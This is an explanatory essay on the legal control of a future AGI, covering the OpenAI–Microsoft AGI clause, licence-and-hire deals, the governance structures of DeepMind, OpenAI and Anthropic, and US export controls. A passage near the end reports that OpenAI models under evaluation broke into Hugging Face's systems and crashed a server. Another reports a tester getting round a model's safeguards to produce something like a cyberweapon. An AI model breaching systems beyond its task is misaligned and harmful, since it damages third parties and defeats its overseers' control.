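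Under the terms that OpenAI published, Microsoft would no longer lose access to the models when an AGI was verified. It could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. Verification would also end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue.

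Lockwood points out in notes on the deal that the boundary between models and research was unclear. Microsoft kept its rights to weights and model architecture because they didn't count as research, but the research category did include models "intended for internal deployment or research only". OpenAI might therefore have excluded Microsoft from an AGI by having the panel verify that it was an AGI and using it only inside the company, perhaps to design better models, though it would have had to give up selling the AGI to customers.

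Microsoft gained permission to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models had to stay below a limit on computing power, which the companies described as significantly above what was then used to train leading models. This gave OpenAI a reason to delay declaring AGI, since a declaration would free Microsoft from the limit. But verification would let OpenAI stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft. Newspapers have put that share at 20%, so on sales of $100 billion a year, OpenAI would have paid Microsoft $20 billion for each year without a verified AGI. Verification would also have spread the outstanding payments over a longer period.

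### April 2026: fixed dates

OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it remained the same, but they dropped both two months later. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage as before and up to a total cap. Willison reads the quoted phrase as the end of the AGI clause.

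The immediate cause of the new deal between OpenAI and Microsoft was a dispute about cloud computing. OpenAI wanted to sell products through Amazon, and Microsoft thought this might break their contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Amazon had said in February that it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Under the new terms, OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models.

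Nobody now has to decide whether OpenAI has built an AGI, and neither company gains anything under the licence by claiming that it has. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights in return for a fixed term. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, quotes an analyst who thinks Microsoft can now choose the best models from several developers, while OpenAI has to be the best to attract cloud providers. The companies did not mention research methods in the April announcement, so it is unclear whether Microsoft can still use them.

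### If OpenAI declared AGI in 2027

Suppose that OpenAI's board declares on 1 January 2027 that a model it is about to sell is an AGI.

Under the 2019 terms, Microsoft would have no right to the AGI. It could keep selling products built on 2026 models, but customers would soon want something better. OpenAI could itself sell the AGI or license it to Amazon.

The result would be much the same under the 2023 terms if the board relied on the Charter's definition. If it relied on the profit test, it would have to persuade Microsoft that the model could earn about $100 billion. That figure might have risen by then. Luciano-Adams reports that Microsoft's target return under the 2023 terms was $92 billion and would grow by 20% a year from 2025, so it would exceed $132 billion after two increases. Microsoft would have an incentive to find OpenAI's forecast too optimistic.

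Under the October 2025 terms, nothing would change until the panel decided. If it agreed with OpenAI in June 2027, Microsoft would lose its rights to the research methods three and a half years early, along with its exclusive rights and its claim to OpenAI's future revenue. Microsoft could still use the AGI through 2032. If the panel disagreed, the declaration would have no effect.

Under the current terms, Microsoft could use the AGI through 2032 and would keep receiving its share of revenue through 2030, unless the payments reached the cap first. OpenAI's declaration that it had built AGI would not change the licence or the payments.

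| Terms | Who decides | What Microsoft loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Any right to the AGI | Older models |
| 2023 | The board; Microsoft must agree if OpenAI relies on profits | Later models | Older models |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then the panel | Research methods, exclusive rights and revenue share | The AGI, if OpenAI sells it, through 2032 |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing | The AGI through 2032 and capped revenue share through 2030 |

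OpenAI would own the AGI in all four versions. Under the first two, it could have kept Microsoft from using the AGI, but under the current terms it can't do so for about six years. Any AI model will probably stop being worth running before then, though Microsoft can also use the better models OpenAI makes in the meantime.

### Why a contract about AGI is hard to enforce

Courts can enforce a contract that depends on an uncertain event, such as a drug's approval, if they can tell whether the event has happened. AGI is harder to recognise, partly because the Charter's definition is loose. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* also asks whether anyone can measure a system's performance before people use it in the real world, or while legal or ethical concerns slow its use.

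If a model wrote better software than nearly all programmers but needed a person to check its plans every few days, OpenAI could find respected experts who considered it an AGI, and Microsoft could find others who didn't. A judge would have to decide using the imprecise definition both companies had signed.

The $100 billion test depended on a forecast of what OpenAI's systems could earn, although it looks more exact because accountants can count profits. It also measured commercial success more than intelligence, so a popular chatbot that was no AGI might pass, and an AGI might fail if competitors sold equally good models at low prices.

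Giving one side the decision avoids some of these problems. Microsoft could still have sued, because American courts generally require a party with this kind of discretion to use it in good faith. It might have won if board members had written to each other that the model wasn't an AGI but they wanted to escape the contract. It would have had a much weaker case if they had sincerely accepted a broad reading of the definition.

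A panel makes the outcome in court more predictable, since judges usually uphold decisions by experts both sides agreed to use. The panel would still have to interpret the same vague words, and either company might dispute who sits on it.

In February 2024, Musk filed a suit in San Francisco asking the court to rule that GPT-4 was an AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He withdrew it that June, before any judge had ruled on this, and later sued in federal court. He would probably have lost, because GPT-4 could not do most people's jobs. A similar claim about the models of late 2026 would be far harder to dismiss.

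Even a clear ruling might come too late, because lawsuits take years and a new generation of models arrives every few months. A court could order Microsoft to delete the weights, but Microsoft's engineers would remember the methods they had learned. OpenAI might therefore have won its case and still faced a competitor that knew how to build an AGI. The 2023 agreement let Microsoft place 20 of its engineers inside OpenAI, where Nadella accepted that they would make up about a tenth of the engineering staff. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* adds that Microsoft engineers reportedly downloaded important OpenAI software without following the agreed procedures.

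### Whether licences should end at AGI

The best argument for such a clause is that a small laboratory has to sell something to pay for its research but may not want to sell the final result. OpenAI needed billions of dollars years before anyone could say what an AGI would do or who should be allowed to use it. The clause let it raise the money and postpone that decision. An investor could earn a good return from the earlier models without acquiring a right to a system that might be dangerous or worth more than the rest of the economy.

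It also gave OpenAI some bargaining power against Microsoft, a much larger company. Without it, Microsoft would have had less reason to accept OpenAI's new corporate structure in 2025.

The main argument against the clause is that it turned a judgement about a machine's abilities into a dispute about money. OpenAI stood to gain billions by calling a model an AGI, and Microsoft by denying it, so outsiders could trust neither company's judgement. This could be dangerous if governments or the public relied on the companies to announce AGI. AI abilities also tend to improve unevenly and gradually, so under a contract with one threshold, a huge sum can depend on a small difference between two models.

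The clause restrained only Microsoft. OpenAI could have declared AGI and then sold it to anyone, whether or not that was good for humanity. The clause also offered the public little protection because the two companies could amend their contract whenever they liked. They removed it when AGI began to look close enough for the clause to matter.

A licence could instead depend on a fixed date, or on narrower events that an outsider can check. For example, it might exclude any model that passes a specified test of its ability to copy itself to other computers. Such a test would miss some dangerous systems, but both companies would know what they had agreed to. If the owner wants to prevent misuse, limits on how the licensee may use every model seem more useful than a clause that ends the licence when AGI is achieved.

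### Buying the licence and hiring the staff

In March 2024, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of the founders of Inflection AI, along with most of the company's roughly 70 employees. It had earlier prepared to do the same with OpenAI, a larger company. Inflection had built a chatbot called Pi and the models behind it. Microsoft reportedly paid about $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to the models and another $30 million for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring.

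If a company hires an engineer from another company and also gets a licence to that company's secrets, she can lawfully carry on where she stopped. The licence would be worth less without her know-how.

The start-up keeps its name, its customers, its remaining staff and ownership of everything its employees had already assigned to it. It can license the same technology to others. It usually passes much of the payment to its investors. It may struggle to compete without its best researchers. Inflection, for example, stopped trying to build the most capable models and turned to AI services for businesses.

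Google made a similar deal in August 2024 with Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion. It got a non-exclusive licence and hired the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, with about 30 of the 130 staff. Both men had worked at Google before, and Shazeer became one of the leaders of its Gemini models. Character.AI kept its service and began to rely more on models made by others.

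Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology apparently affected who got Windsurf, a start-up that made a coding tool. OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, but Windsurf reportedly didn't want Microsoft to get its technology, because Microsoft sold a competing tool and had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. The deal fell through in July 2025. Google then paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology and hired its chief executive and around 40 others. Within days another AI company, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf, including the product, the brand, the intellectual property and most of the staff. Cognition owned Windsurf's code, but Google could use it and employed several of the people who had written it.

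The sums paid in such deals have since grown. In December 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to license technology from Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and to hire its founder and other senior staff. The press reported that the deal was worth about $20 billion. Groq continued as a separate company with a new chief executive and kept its cloud service.

Ben could end up in such a deal if he resigned before he had his idea, as Alleshouse did, and founded a start-up to develop it. Suppose a large company then paid $2 billion for a non-exclusive licence to his training method and hired him. The start-up would still own the original method, but his new employer would own any improvement he made in his job and any AGI that the improved version produced. The start-up could sell the original method to a competitor, which would have to develop the improvements without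 Ben.

### How regulators have responded

American companies must notify the government before they complete a large acquisition of shares or assets. Hiring people doesn't count as an acquisition of assets, and a non-exclusive licence generally doesn't either, because the owner can still use the technology and license it to others. The parties can therefore close a multibillion-dollar deal in days, whereas a full merger review may take a year.

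The authorities can still investigate a deal even if the companies did not have to report it. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began examining whether Microsoft had arranged the Inflection deal to avoid a merger review, and the Justice Department later looked into Google's deal with Character.AI. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would look more closely at such deals. By then, neither agency had challenged one in court.

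Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ruled in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence, amounted to a merger that it could review. It then approved the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger but couldn't review it, because the EU's highest court had just ruled that national authorities may not refer a deal to the Commission if they have no power to review it themselves.

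In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft had considerable influence over OpenAI but didn't control it, so the CMA could not review their partnership as a merger. A licence to use another company's AGI might escape review for the same reason if the licensee hired none of the owner's employees and the owner remained independent.

The British approach seems more realistic, since a company that has a start-up's technology and researchers has most of what it would have bought in a merger. But once the researchers have moved, regulators can't order them to return to their old jobs, though they can cancel an exclusive term or require a company to license its technology to others. Regulators would have the best chance of stopping a deal before it closed if the buyer wanted an exclusive licence to an AGI, because exclusive licences are much more likely to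 require advance notice.

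## Company structures meant to limit the owner's control

A company that buys an AI laboratory outright normally controls everything the laboratory makes. DeepMind's founders tried to avoid this when they sold their London company to Google in 2014. They wanted Google's money and computers, but they didn't want Google alone to control an AGI. They spent about seven years looking for a legal structure that would prevent that but, as far as outsiders can tell, failed to get one.

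OpenAI and Anthropic limit investors' control through their own company rules. A charity appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's, so investors can own most of the shares in either company without being able to choose most of its board.

### The agreement DeepMind made before the sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI, and Google later bought it for $600 million. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (1843 magazine, 2019) reports that Hassabis didn't need to sell, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by making games. He could therefore insist on conditions, and he spent much of 2013 negotiating them.

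One result was a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. Senior London barristers drew it up, and the two companies signed it the year before the sale. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, "whenever it may be created", under the control of an Ethics Board. All three founders reportedly sat on the board.

Hodson's account of the contract relies on an anonymous source, who said the contract gave DeepMind solid legal backing. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about it. 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* repeated the story with more confidence than one unnamed source can support.

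Even on Hodson's account, the agreement dealt with control and did not change ownership. Google owned all of DeepMind's shares, and DeepMind owned the rights to its staff's work. The Ethics Board might have decided how to use an AGI, but any profits would presumably have gone to Google.

Google might have been able to change or cancel the agreement after the sale. Two companies that sign a contract can normally do this if both agree, and Google could have controlled both sides by replacing DeepMind's directors. English law allows a contract to give other people the right to enforce it, so the barristers could have guarded against this by giving that right to the founders or the Ethics Board. Nobody has published the text, so outsiders can't tell whether they did.

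### Seven years of talks with Google

The founders soon wanted something stronger. An oversight board met in 2015, with Elon Musk attending, but the meeting failed. That December, Musk helped found OpenAI, partly because he didn't want Google to be the only company with an AGI.

Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book about DeepMind, describes the negotiations that followed. The founders proposed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet, by then Google's parent company, and three independents. Either company would have needed the support of at least two independents to outvote the other. Alphabet's control would therefore have depended largely on who chose the independents and whether Alphabet could replace them.

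The founders also wanted to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company", which would serve the world as well as its shareholders. British law has no such form. The nearest is a community interest company, which must use its assets to benefit a community and answers to a regulator. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the founders had also looked at structures that nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI.

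They planned to raise $5 billion and leave if Alphabet refused. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion. The rest might have seemed within reach, since DeepMind was still fairly cheap to run. According to Hodson, it lost £282 million in 2017, after charging other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. At that rate, $5 billion would have lasted more than ten years. Training later models would have used it up much sooner. OpenAI needed $10 billion from Microsoft for such training in 2023 alone.

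The talks between Google and DeepMind got as far as a $15 billion term sheet, an outline that doesn't normally oblige anyone to complete the deal, but the two never completed it. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the negotiations and that DeepMind had told its staff. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain.

Alphabet had little reason to agree to the founders' proposals. It already owned DeepMind, and it would have kept paying for research it no longer fully controlled. The founders had much more bargaining power in 2013, when they could still refuse to sell.

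### Why the threat to leave was weak

DeepMind's researchers couldn't take its property with them if they resigned. Under the Patents Act, DeepMind owned the inventions they made in their normal duties. It also owned the copyright in their code, and Google owned DeepMind. The founders would have had to rebuild their systems without using DeepMind's confidential methods. A licence would have solved that problem, as it did for Microsoft when it hired Inflection's staff, but Google was unlikely to grant one to people who were leaving to compete with it.

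The founders also stood to lose some of the money Google had promised them for the company if they left before a fixed period ended. Hodson puts the value of Hassabis's stock at around £100 million, and reports that a source suggested Alphabet had pushed back the end of that period by two years. British courts also enforce reasonable non-compete clauses, so any researcher who had signed one might have had to wait months before joining the new laboratory.

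Recruiting colleagues for the new company would have been risky too. Directors and senior staff owe their employer a duty of loyalty until they leave. In QBE v Dymoke (2012), senior employees of an insurer secretly planned a rival business and recruited colleagues for it while still in their jobs. The High Court temporarily barred them from competing, to keep them from profiting from the head start.

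Still, the threat had some force, because much of what Google had bought was the team. Hodson thought Hassabis had considerable power over Google, DeepMind's only shareholder, because the researchers were loyal to him and Google would rather keep them on his terms than lose them to Facebook.

DeepMind's staff would have had to start again if they had left. OpenAI's staff were far better placed in November 2023, because Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, already had a licence to OpenAI's technology.

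### What remains of the DeepMind agreement

Neither Google nor DeepMind has said publicly whether the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement is still in force. *Responsibility & Safety*, Google DeepMind's description of its oversight, mentions neither the agreement nor the Ethics Board. It describes two internal groups. Two DeepMind executives chair the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects against Google's AI principles and advises the teams working on them. The AGI Safety Council, which Legg leads, works on extreme risks from future AGI systems.

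Legg, one of the three founders, still has a formal role in AGI safety. But he works for the company he is supposed to restrain, and nothing on the page suggests that his council could overrule Google's management.

DeepMind's medical work had already shown how little an advisory group could do. In 2016 Suleyman promised nobody would ever link patient data with Google's products or services, and DeepMind appointed an independent panel to review its health division. In November 2018 Google took over the division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said it would move their contracts to Google only with their consent. The panel could criticise the takeover but had no power to stop it. One member, Mike Bracken, had resigned in 2017, reportedly because he thought the panel was window-dressing. Its chairman, Julian Huppert, disagreed and said its members' freedom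 to speak openly made it more radical than Bracken had expected.

If Ana built an AGI while working for DeepMind in London, the safest assumption would be that Alphabet controlled it. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes in Alphabet, so the two of them could make the final decision. If the old agreement survives, someone with a right to enforce it would have to produce it.

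### A charity that controls OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later created a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors but capped their returns. In December 2024 it proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would give up control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states.

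In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit, in this case ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' returns. OpenAI Group and its subsidiaries develop the models, so an AGI made by OpenAI's staff would belong to the for-profit side.

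The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time. Vested Finance's *OpenAI Is Going Public. But Here's the Complicated Part* puts Microsoft's share at roughly 27% and that of employees and other investors at 47%. By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion.

The Foundation's control comes from a separate kind of stock, Class N, which carries the right to appoint the company's directors. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026), written by two members of a coalition critical of OpenAI, points out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% and still control the board. If Ana worked at OpenAI, she couldn't use her shares to vote for a director, though they might make her rich.

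### What the Foundation can decide

The most detailed public account of the Foundation's powers is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), in which he promised not to oppose the restructuring. Only the Foundation's board can appoint directors of OpenAI Group. The board can also remove them, but the memorandum doesn't describe that power as exclusive.

OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to:

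- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- agree to a sale of the company or of material assets
- issue more Class N stock, or in most cases create other stock that can vote for directors
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

Selling an AGI's weights outright would surely count as a sale of material assets, so the Foundation could block it. But the Foundation could not take back the rights Microsoft already has under its licence.

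When OpenAI Group's directors deal with "safety and security issues", they may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can stop it from releasing a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend OpenAI Group's board meetings but cannot be one of the company's directors.

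The Foundation can also ask for free access to OpenAI Group's models, research and staff if it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation, a charity, could therefore in principle insist on using an AGI owned by OpenAI Group, a for-profit company, though the terms must preserve the value of the company's intellectual property.

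The Foundation's board could one day give up its Class N stock, and the Foundation would then lose most of these rights. The Foundation must give the Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in the Class N rights. The memorandum doesn't give him a veto, but 21 days should be enough time to ask a judge to intervene. The two sides agreed to settle disputes in the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither can end the agreement alone.

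### How the Foundation has used its powers

The committee has delayed model releases. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other releases. He said the company hadn't resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, found this encouraging but noted that OpenAI hadn't explained when or why the committee acted.

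The campaign was more worried about the committee's independence and resources. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there was no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them supervise the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation at the trial as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

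In September 2026, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. A director who votes at the Foundation to restrain the company may therefore be opposing a decision she helped make on the company's board. The memorandum gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards, and each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

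The most serious test so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, staff had linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that it didn't have to be stopped. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. Not For Private Gain doubts that people thinking only of the mission would have made these decisions. That may be unfair, since engineers can misjudge a risk without thinking about profit. But OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs, which it would have needed to know about to use its veto.

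Critics Aguilar and Bracy say no independent appraiser confirmed that the charity's 26% stake in OpenAI Group was fair compensation for the assets and rights it gave up. They say a court could still order OpenAI to give the charity more shares. The Attorney General's promise not to object depended partly on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was fair. In July 2026 Aguilar and Bracy wrote that his office had confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, but they didn't say what the investigation covered.

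A stock market listing would test the structure again. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion. Aguilar and Bracy say that no charity of this kind has taken public a company it controls.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk sued to undo OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He accused Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

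Musk had earlier asked for an order to stop the restructuring while the case continued, arguing that OpenAI lacked the approval of the two attorneys general. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused, as OpenAI (2026) noted in a later court filing. At the trial, she kept both sides from discussing the dangers of AGI in detail. She told them the question was "whether there was a breach of charitable trust", according to The Information.

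OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations and that OpenAI had needed the new structure to compete with Google DeepMind. The court never decided who was right. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of evidence and two hours of deliberation, a jury of nine found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury was only advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims "as untimely", according to Fortune (2026). The verdict form covered only the deadline, according to The Decoder.

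Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. DW reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact. Appeal courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) describes a possible second phase of the trial to deal with Musk's separate competition law claims.

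Musk wouldn't have owned OpenAI's models even if he had won everything he asked for. The verdict left open whether OpenAI's restructuring was lawful, and it doesn't bind the attorneys general, who weren't parties to the case. They matter more than Musk in any future dispute, because American law generally relies on them to enforce a charity's purpose. A member of the public usually can't sue, even if the charity exists to benefit all humanity. A donor sometimes can, but Musk's case shows that such a claim can fail before a court reaches the main question.

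### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its founders thought this wasn't enough. Anthropic explains that the legal form lets directors weigh the public interest against profit but doesn't make them accountable to the public. In 2023 the company therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees who aren't employees or investors.

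The trustees hold special Class T shares, which let them elect and remove some directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) says the shares also entitle them to advance notice of certain important decisions. Their power grew in stages until they could elect a majority of the seven-member board. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, quotes Anthropic's announcement of 14 April 2026 that Vas Narasimhan's appointment gave Trust-appointed directors a majority.

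The trustees choose new trustees themselves, so neither investors nor the public can vote a trustee out. In July 2026 they appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

The Trust can't directly order Anthropic to withhold an AGI. It would have to persuade its elected directors to give management that order, or replace them with people who would. That could take weeks, and the directors also have legal duties to shareholders. OpenAI's safety committee can act faster because it can halt a release itself.

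Most trusts have beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect their duties. Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust", which exists to pursue a goal and has no particular beneficiaries. Under its terms, the company can enforce it, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Someone worried about an AGI's effect on the public would have to convince one of them to act.

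Anthropic has said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority rises as those powers grow. It describes this as protection in case the experimental arrangement goes wrong. AI Lab Watch, a website that follows AI companies' safety practices, cited it as a reason to doubt that the Trust could do anything shareholders opposed, at a time when the Trust elected only some of the directors. The Trust now has its board majority, but Anthropic hasn't published the full rules, and there is no public example of the trustees defeating the investors on something the investors cared about.

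Extra votes for the founders could make shareholders' power over the Trust more important. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that it plans to give its founders shares with extra votes. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, owns only about 2% of the company. The founders' votes could stop outside investors from abolishing the Trust, or help to remove it if the founders turned against it. The details weren't settled when the report appeared, so it isn't clear whether these votes would count towards the supermajority.

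### Who could stop the release of an AGI

In this side-by-side comparison of the formal positions, the entry for DeepMind is based on the assumption that the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement has no practical effect today.

| Company | Who can stop a release | Who can remove them | Can an outsider enforce the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google's management; internal councils advise | Alphabet's board, which its shareholders elect | No known way |
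| OpenAI | Management, the company's board, or the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board can remove directors and committee members | California's Attorney General can go to court; the public generally can't |
| Anthropic | Management or the company's board | The Trust can remove the directors it elects; enough shareholders can change the Trust's powers | The company and some shareholders can enforce the Trust; the public can't |

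Someone could gain a right to sue by buying enough shares, because Delaware law lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue if its directors fail to balance profit with the public benefit. Together, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. A listing would make such a suit much easier to bring against OpenAI or Anthropic, since 2% of a company worth $852 billion is about $17 billion. The judge would still give the directors wide discretion over how to balance the two.

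The promises that outsiders can enforce may also be the weaker ones. In its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous models, OpenAI says that it will stop developing a model once the model reaches a critical level of ability in certain fields. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI left this promise out of the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. The state can penalise OpenAI for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework. To enforce the Preparedness Framework, the public depends mainly on OpenAI's directors and on attorneys general willing to treat it as part of the charity's mission.

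### Whether the rules can withstand investors

Supporters of these structures can point to decisions that would probably have gone differently without them. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control in 2025 because the attorneys general had a charity to protect. Kolter's committee held back models that OpenAI was ready to release. Anthropic's Trust got its majority on the board, as the company had promised investors.

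The rules are also hard to ignore once a company has written them into its charter. Directors the Foundation appoints don't lose their seats because the share price falls, and a judge can cancel a decision made without the Foundation's required approval. Aguilar and Bracy want financial regulators to warn investors about the Foundation's control because the mission could one day cost shareholders money, which would happen only if that control had some effect.

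The argument against these structures is that an AI company keeps needing money, and investors can ask for changes each time it raises more. A funder that can refuse to pay for the next training run has power over the company even without a vote on its board. OpenAI, for example, dropped its caps on investors' returns as it sought larger and larger sums. DeepMind's founders depended on Alphabet for nearly all their funding and couldn't get even a minority of independent directors.

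Employees can add to this pressure, as OpenAI's did in 2023 when they made the nonprofit board reinstate Sam Altman. The board retained full legal authority to dismiss him, but it couldn't make the dismissal last.

The supporters seem right about smaller decisions, and the sceptics about those that threaten the whole business. Delaying a model by a few weeks costs investors fairly little. Permanently withholding one on which the company had spent tens of billions of dollars would cost them far more, and nobody has publicly tried it. The Foundation is better protected than Anthropic's Trust in a conflict with investors, because shareholders can't vote to abolish its rights and an attorney general can defend them in court. But its directors would have to want the conflict, and nearly all of them also help to run the company.

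If an AGI earned enough to pay for its own chips, the company would no longer have to keep investors happy, and the people with formal control could refuse investors' demands more easily. The structure would protect a reckless board from investors as well as a good one, and the board might also become harder for anyone else to restrain.

OpenAI might not release its first AGI. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman told an interviewer in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have what he considers an AGI internally by the end of the year. The memorandum expressly lets the safety committee halt a release, but it is less clear about whether the committee can halt the use of a model inside the company, for example to design the next one. The committee oversees the safety of "model development" as well as deployment, so its chairman could argue that running an AGI internally is a safety decision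 that needs approval. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines the committee's approval right, or said publicly what it counts as a question of safety and security.

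## What governments can block, take or compel

The directors who control the release of an AGI would still have to obey the government. The United States can restrict a company's dealings with foreigners, use its patented methods without permission, and make it fill military orders before anyone else's. The company remains the owner in all three cases. The government could take ownership only if a statute allowed it, and it would have to pay what the property is worth.

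### Export controls

The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter, with immediate effect. It has done this fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

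On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received such a letter about its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter meant that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access to them anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

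David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got around Fable's safeguards and obtained something like a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about. On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day.

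The department's legal case was untested. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, although the letter covered foreigners from every country.

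Someone who sends a model a question and reads the answer also probably hasn't received an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that using software over the internet isn't an export if the user receives no code or technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that the department didn't already have that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user never sees the model's weights. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, but that seems a weak reason to treat every conversation as a transfer of technology.

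The government has a much better case for controlling the weights themselves, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest fit with export law. It could probably stop Ana's company from sending its AGI to a data centre in London. If Ana were neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, the government could also bar her from handling the weights of the model she had trained.

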